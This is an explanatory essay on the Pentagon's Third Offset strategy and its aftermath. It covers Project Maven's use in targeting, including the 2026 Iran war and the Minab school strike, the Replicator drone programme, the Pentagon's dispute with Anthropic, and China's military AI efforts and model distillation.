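- Network-enabled autonomous weapons would share information and act with little human direction. An early step was the Strategic Capabilities Office's test of about a hundred small Perdix drones, which cooperated on reconnaissance.

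The last category was rather loose. Work also included lasers, electromagnetic rail guns and hypersonic missiles, none of which needs AI. The F-35 is also an odd example, since the Pentagon had designed it long before anyone spoke of a third offset. Work was partly renaming things the military was already doing, much as Perry had built his strategy from existing projects.

Work argued that people should stay involved, and he liked to cite a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters and supercomputers. But the tournament could not show that human-machine teams would keep their advantage as the machines improved, and chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little. War is much less orderly than chess, however, and Work reasonably argued that a thinking enemy would change its behaviour in ways that old data could not predict.

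In 2016, Work gave an assurance that the Pentagon was not trying to build "Skynet", the hostile machine intelligence of the *Terminator* films, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He said AI would speed up human control of forces, not replace it. But he admitted to Eliason that how to keep people involved in decisions to use lethal force was still "a debate we have to have". The plan had this problem from the start, because the faster a battle network works, the harder it is for a person to make each decision.

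### How good was the history?

Gentile and colleagues call the terms First and Second Offset "ahistorical" because nobody in Eisenhower's administration called the New Look an offset. They also write that the Third Offset rested on "an understanding of history that cannot be proven", because no Soviet invasion tested the earlier offsets.

The complaint that the "offset" label was applied in hindsight is fair for the 1950s but much weaker for the 1970s. In his January 1981 annual report, Harold Brown told Congress that technology could "help offset numerical advantages of an adversary", and *Beyond the Third Offset* (Hasik, 2018) counts 15 uses of "offset" in that report. Brown and Perry knew they had an offset strategy. The numbered sequence came later, recasting the New Look as an earlier offset strategy and leaving room for a third.

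Work's colleagues cared little whether the sequence was accurate. Stephanie O'Sullivan, then the second most senior US intelligence official, said that Work wanted to "give them permission to think outside the lines", and that the "myth" of the earlier offsets helped. Grant told Manea that the link to the Cold War was deliberate, because that was the last time the Pentagon had organised itself to compete with a particular opponent. Gentile and colleagues accept this defence, calling the story's accuracy "beside the point" and comparing the story to the histories that military units tell to build cohesion.

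This is a good defence of the label as a way to motivate people, but not of Work's argument, because he also used the history as evidence. "We know it works" is a factual claim, and he stretched the facts to support it. He said in December 2015 that a big demonstration of Assault Breaker in 1977 had shaken the Soviet military, but DARPA only began the programme in 1978. He also said the precision weapons effort had "unquestionably" helped to end the Cold War, a much stronger claim than Marshal Ogarkov's writings can support.

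The Strategist's *The ephemeral offset strategy* (2016), from an Australian defence think tank, also objects that the United States had little competition in the 1980s, when the Soviet economy was failing and China had not yet become rich. Even a mediocre strategy might have looked good then. The earlier cases support a more modest claim than Work's, that the Pentagon can pursue a difficult technology for many years and end up with weapons that work. They cannot show that doing so will deter a great power, especially one with a strong economy.

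### Was there a theory of victory?

Hasik, a professor at the National Defense University, accepted that an offset strategy could be a good idea but thought this one was incomplete. A strategy needs a theory of victory, an explanation of how its means will defeat or deter the opponent at an acceptable cost. He could not see how AI would make up for China's numbers and closeness to the likely battlefield, unless fleets of armed robots constantly stood guard in the western Pacific. Faster computers would not help a ship that had run out of interceptors, which often cost more than the missiles they destroy.

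AI might even help China more than the United States, because American expeditions depend on ports, airbases, aircraft carriers and huge stocks of supplies, all of which are good targets for intelligent weapons. Hasik suggested that the United States could instead blockade China's sea trade from beyond the range of most Chinese missiles, which would need no new technology.

Another of Work's former aides, Ylli Bajraktari, rejected the charge when Manea asked him about it in *Interview with Ylli Bajraktari* (2025). He said the theory was deterrence by denial, in which the United States would show that it could find and destroy an attacking force before the attacker achieved its aims. Work had used the same term in December 2015, so the explanation was not invented afterwards. Grant instead told Manea that the Third Offset was "a competitive strategy, not a military strategy", and that its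 critics were asking for something it had never tried to provide. James Mattis, who became Secretary of Defense in 2017, similarly called it a way of getting new capabilities from which others could then build strategies.

Bajraktari is right that Work had a clear aim. But deterrence by denial only describes what American forces must be able to do, and Hasik's criticism holds because Work's five elements do not explain how AI would get enough of those forces across the Pacific in time. Hasik's own alternative, a blockade, works slowly. China could take Taiwan before the blockade did much damage, and the United States would then have to persuade China to give the island back.

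Hasik also accused Work of talking about organisation and doctrine while concentrating on technology. Work insisted that he cared about both. He called for "an AirLand Battle 2.0" in London in September 2015, according to Cronk's *Work Calls for Third Offset Strategy to Bolster Future of Warfighting* (2015). He also funded war games to help officers think of new ways to fight. But his speech in Brussels in April 2016 was almost entirely about AI and autonomous systems. Work left office while the services were still developing their new doctrines.

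### What remained after 2017

Work's successor, Patrick Shanahan, had less interest in the project, and the senior panel that had directed it met for the last time in the summer of 2018. Gentile and colleagues write that the Third Offset produced no set of weapons that offset Chinese or Russian strengths, and that it was too early to say whether it ever would. But they judge it a success in changing how the Pentagon thought. Their main evidence is the 2018 National Defense Strategy, in which Mattis made competition between states, "not terrorism", the main concern of American security. He also listed AI and autonomy among the important technologies and acknowledged that private companies were behind much of the innovation.

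The first half of this verdict is a little harsh if it means the Third Offset failed, since precision weapons took more than 15 years to go from the original LRRDPP to the Gulf War. The second half depends largely on interviews with people who had worked on the Third Offset or the 2018 strategy and had reason to see a connection between them. Gentile and colleagues concede that no one can prove a direct link, and that other senior officials were already moving in the same direction. China's growing power and Russia's seizure of Crimea would probably have turned the Pentagon's attention to great powers anyway. Work's more distinctive contribution was to make AI central to the response.

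Work continued to promote military AI as vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, where Bajraktari was executive director. In its final report of March 2021, the commission called for the armed forces to be ready to use AI by 2025 and for federal spending on non-defence AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026. The commission shared Work's view that AI would matter across the whole military and that much of it would come from private companies. It also warned that the United States could lose its military-technical advantage within a decade if it adopted AI too slowly.

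The commission argued more defensively than Work had in 2015, presenting AI as necessary to avoid falling behind rather than as a way to regain a clear lead. Setting a deadline for being ready to use AI also does not identify which Chinese strength the AI is supposed to offset. Bajraktari still used the language of offsets in 2025, when he discussed a possible "Offset X" with Manea. He thought it needed no new technological revolution because AI, autonomy and human-machine teaming were still the right technologies. The Pentagon's task, in his view, was to deploy them quickly and in large numbers.

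## What AI has delivered: Project Maven, Replicator and China's response

Work's argument assumed that the United States could field military AI before its rivals did. Project Maven, which he started three months before he left office, became the main test of this assumption. The Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team Project Maven* (2017), his memo from April of that year, set up a small team to get AI into use quickly, beginning with the campaign against Islamic State. American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and Work wanted software to review some of it. He asked for results in "90-day sprints" and for monthly reports to him.

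The team had six members at first, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Work's aide Greg Grant told Manea that most AI projects in the Pentagon were then "hobby projects", and that Work needed something soldiers could see working. This matched William Perry's old advice to begin with small successes.

### Project Maven and the Google protest

People first labelled objects in drone footage by hand. Engineers used the labelled images to train computer-vision software, which then marked similar objects in new video. In 2017 Project Maven's chief, Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, said the project would start with 38 classes of object. The Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* reported that he hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He also said AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time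 soon".

American forces were using Project Maven's software in Iraq, Syria and Somalia by December 2017, eight months after the memo that created the project. Assault Breaker's submunitions had taken more than a decade to reach service, although finding trucks in a video is much easier than hitting moving tanks with weapons released from a missile.

The software was soon helping to choose targets, though people still made the decisions. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026) describes the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men, and a third, a farm labourer called Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were civilians going home from work, but the US military rejected the claim. The paper also finds that civilian harm in Somalia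 increased after Maven arrived there. This doesn't show that Maven was the cause, because the United States had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia the same year, and the number of strikes that used Maven is still classified.

Google supplied some of the early technology. In April 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". Some resigned. In June the company told staff it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

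Eisenhower never had this problem with the government laboratories that designed nuclear warheads. Work knew that private companies would lead in AI, but he had said more about how easily rivals could buy their products than about the companies refusing to sell. Project Maven continued despite the protest, with Palantir, a data analysis company, replacing Google as the main contractor. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025 and has since agreed to provide AI for the Pentagon's classified networks.

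### From watching video to planning strikes

Palantir's main product for the project is the Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes how it works. The system puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Computer vision draws a yellow box around a possible target, and a person checks it. The system then ranks the aircraft and weapons that could attack the target, taking account of distance, fuel and time. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Officers previously had to copy this information by hand between eight or nine systems. The Maven Smart System is the closest the Pentagon has come to the AI-enabled battle network that Work described in 2015.

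The best evidence that Maven saves labour comes from exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. About 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had relied on more than 2,000. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, later raised the system's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, according to GZERO Media (2026), which cites the journalist Katrina Manson.

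Speed was easier to achieve than accuracy. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Computer vision has improved since then, but errors like these are why a person is supposed to check each yellow box.

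The Pentagon also extended Maven to thousands of users at five major commands through a May 2024 contract, according to *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024). In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the system a permanent programme with its own place in the budget. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Most of the growth came after the United States went to war with Iran.

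### The Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS says this was ten times what was possible before Maven. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told a conference that the total reached 13,000 in 38 days and called the result "magic on the battlefield".

Finding and attacking more than 300 targets a day for over five weeks is better evidence than the first-day figure that AI sped up the work, because planners can prepare the opening strikes of a war months in advance.

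It did not bring victory. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), O'Connor says the war was still going on almost nine months later, with Iran attacking American forces in the region and the Strait of Hormuz effectively blockaded. By July the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that he had mostly exhausted his list of targets. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". They could not learn from Maven whether destroying more targets would make Iran give in. That is a failure of strategy more than of software, but Hasik had made a similar complaint in 2018, when he said the Third Offset lacked a theory of victory.

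Like Iraq in 1991, Iran is a weaker opponent than the strategy was meant for, so the war shows that Maven works at scale but not that it would survive Chinese jamming, cyberattacks and strikes on satellites.

### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. According to O'Connor, it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, but press reports had described much of what investigators learned.

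The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military base. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising Los Angeles Times reporting, says that an analyst noticed changes at the site years before the war and left a note, but nobody acted on it because the military's systems were not properly connected. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that reviewers who did not compare old and new pictures would have had little reason to doubt that the building was military.

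Sources disagree about how much AI was to blame. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that investigators listed old intelligence and reliance on AI-assisted targeting among the causes. Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault, and Semafor's sources blamed people. Crootof (2026) points out that American forces had made similar mistakes without much help from AI, including a 2015 attack on a hospital in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people.

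Palantir may be right that its software worked as designed, since the wrong information was in the military's records before the war began. But Maven's main selling point is that it brings all the relevant information together, and here it apparently did not. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up their errors. When a staff has to approve hundreds of targets a day, each reviewer also has less time to notice that a picture is out of date. Work's assurance that people would stay in control meant less if they had no time to check the targets.

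### The quarrel with Anthropic

At the start of the war, Maven used Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. Early in 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "any lawful use" of Claude, but the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which required military contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

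*Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that by October Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, was saying that Claude had "already been replaced" with no effect on operations. A government legal brief disclosed that Maven was using Grok, from Elon Musk's company, against Iran, according to Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk's Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*. Sankar had a commercial reason to say that the switch was easy. If he was right, one company's refusal cannot delay the Pentagon for long, and the choice of model matters less to Maven than the data, software and training around it.

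### Replicator

Maven improved how American forces find targets and plan strikes, whereas Replicator was meant to give them more weapons. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator in August 2023 and promised to field thousands of autonomous drones and boats within 18 to 24 months. They would be "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose, and Hicks said they would help to overcome China's biggest advantage, its mass of ships, missiles and people.

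Ylli Bajraktari, Work's former aide, told Manea that Replicator put the Third Offset's vision into practice. If the United States could not match China "ship-for-ship", it could use large numbers of cheap machines to force China to spend more on defending its expensive ships. This was also a partial answer to Hasik's question about how AI would make up for China's numerical advantage.

By its August 2025 deadline, Replicator had delivered hundreds of systems instead of thousands. Some of the chosen systems were unreliable, and others were too expensive or too slow to build in quantity. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could control many drones from different manufacturers. These problems resemble those of Assault Breaker, whose parts worked better separately than together. Two years was very little time for a weapons programme, and hundreds of drones would have been a respectable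 result if Hicks had not promised thousands.

The Pentagon then moved the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command. Separately, it started Drone Dominance, a billion-dollar programme that aims to buy hundreds of thousands of small attack drones by the end of 2027. The programme draws on the war in Ukraine, where both sides use such drones in huge numbers. But most of these drones fly only tens of kilometres, so they would be little use in a war over Taiwan unless American forces first brought them close to the fighting.

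Ukraine also shows how limited autonomy still is in practice. Grant, who has spent time with Ukrainian front-line units, told Manea that a pilot usually finds a target and taps it on a screen. Software on board then guides the drone for the last part of the flight, when jamming might cut the radio link. It is much harder for software to find targets on its own. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting misses more than half of targets because they are camouflaged.

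### What happened to the word "offset"

Pentagon leaders rarely used the word "offset" by this time. Feinberg wrote of "decision advantage" in his memo on Maven, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised an "AI-first" military in January 2026. Replicator still aimed to offset Chinese numbers, but the Pentagon no longer relied much on the earlier offset strategies to justify that aim.

The label survived mainly outside the government. After the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence closed, Bajraktari and other former staff founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, which proposed a new strategy called Offset-X in 2022 and 2023. It mainly called for spreading forces out, combining people with machines throughout the military, and building better software than China. Bajraktari told Manea that the highest priority was a working network connecting every service's sensors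 and weapons. The Pentagon has pursued one since 2019, but according to CSIS, government auditors found in April 2025 that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide the effort or track its progress.

### China's response

The Chinese military uses the term "intelligentized warfare" for warfare with AI built into weapons, command and decision-making. Its official texts describe three stages of modernisation: mechanisation, "informatization" (digital networks and precision weapons) and intelligentization. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". In 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress to speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. Like Work's three offsets, the stages form a neat sequence, but Chinese planners are trying to complete all three at the same time.

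Public records show that China's military is buying AI as well as writing about it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied thousands of Chinese military contract notices from 2023 and 2024 and found that private companies and universities were winning AI work alongside the big state arms firms. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen military tenders that year referred to models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Chinese researchers also claimed that a system using DeepSeek could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. However, a tender shows only what the military wants, and the researchers' claim is not evidence that officers use such a system.

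Exercises and displays are only slightly more informative. In 2025 state television showed four-legged robots moving with infantry, and the army paraded unmanned aircraft and submarines through Beijing that September. In January 2026 state television reported a test in which one soldier controlled more than 200 drones. None of these demonstrations faced enemy opposition. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its military AI has no combat record comparable to Maven's in Iran.

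Work and Grant had argued in 2019 that China was running an offset strategy of its own. In *Beating the Americans at their Own Game*, they wrote that China had studied American battle networks since the Gulf War and set out to defeat them. They identified five parts to the strategy:

- stealing foreign technology and drawing on civilian companies to catch up
- attacking the communications and sensors that hold an American battle network together
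- building enough long-range missiles to strike effectively first
- keeping some weapons secret until a war
- leading the world in AI and using it to gain military superiority

Their case is strongest on missiles. Grant told Manea in 2025 that China had the world's leading missile force. The case that China followed a single plan is weaker, because a country that feared American air power would probably have done most of these things anyway. The fifth part is a problem for the Third Offset itself, because if both countries expect AI to give them superiority, only the one that uses it better can offset the other's advantages.

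### Can a lead in AI last?

Diffusion, the spread of a technology to other states, is the most serious objection to treating AI as an offset. Steve Welby, who led the revived LRRDPP, said in 2016 that the Second Offset had relied on "unique military technologies developed in our labs". C4ISRNet reported that his colleague William Roper said the new commercial technologies were open to anyone with the money to invest in them. Rivals can buy AI products, download published models, or copy models that their makers try to protect.

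Distillation lets a developer copy a stronger model without stealing it, by training its own model on the stronger one's answers. In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (2026), Elbaum argues that distillation weakens American export controls on advanced chips, because copying a model takes less computing power than building one from scratch. He cites a leaderboard on which the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent. In September 2026, US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale".

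The gap is now also short in time. In December 2026 Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, used benchmark scores to estimate that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model anyone can download, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. Feinberg's memo gave officials roughly six months to make Maven a permanent programme, so an American lead in models could disappear before the Pentagon had completed the administrative steps needed to use it.

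But a lead in models is not yet a lead in fielded forces, since, as Elbaum concedes, the armed services still have to integrate, test and deploy a model before it gives them an edge. Work made a similar point about the years between the world wars, when many countries had tanks, radios and aircraft but, in his view, only Germany combined them into a new way of fighting. France's defeat in 1940, despite its many good tanks, supports his point about organisation. But the example also suggests that such an advantage may not last long. Work said that the other powers were "all fast followers" and that by 1944 the Allies were beating the Germans at their own method.

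In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that a military innovation spreads slowly if it is expensive or forces armed services to reorganise. Aircraft carriers are expensive and require reorganisation, and few countries have operated them well. AI software is fairly cheap to copy, so by his reasoning any lasting advantage would have to come from reorganising around it. Maven fits this well, because it reached 100,000 users only after nine years, a war and extensive retraining.

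Reorganisation is an obstacle for the United States too. Grant told Manea that Russia had created effective drone units after three years of fighting in Ukraine, while NATO armies had no such experience. Ukrainian engineers often fix software within 48 hours of a new kind of jamming appearing. The Russian and Ukrainian armies learned quickly because they had to, and China might do the same in a long war.

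The United States has two advantages that are harder to copy. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers Epoch tracked, compared with 15 percent for China. American companies also have models stronger than the ones they sell, so Raschka's comparison understates their lead. Elbaum proposes that the Pentagon place liaison officers inside these companies and get new models before the public does.

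The armed forces do not automatically gain either advantage. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that a shortage of secure computing power was one of the department's biggest challenges, because the department cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres. Early access to unreleased models would also depend on the companies' consent, and the Pentagon had spent much of that year in a public fight with one of them. Stanley said at the same conference that the Pentagon was "really good" at using AI for tactical tasks but was still working out how to supply a war that lasted 90 or 180 days, a problem that more computing power would not solve.
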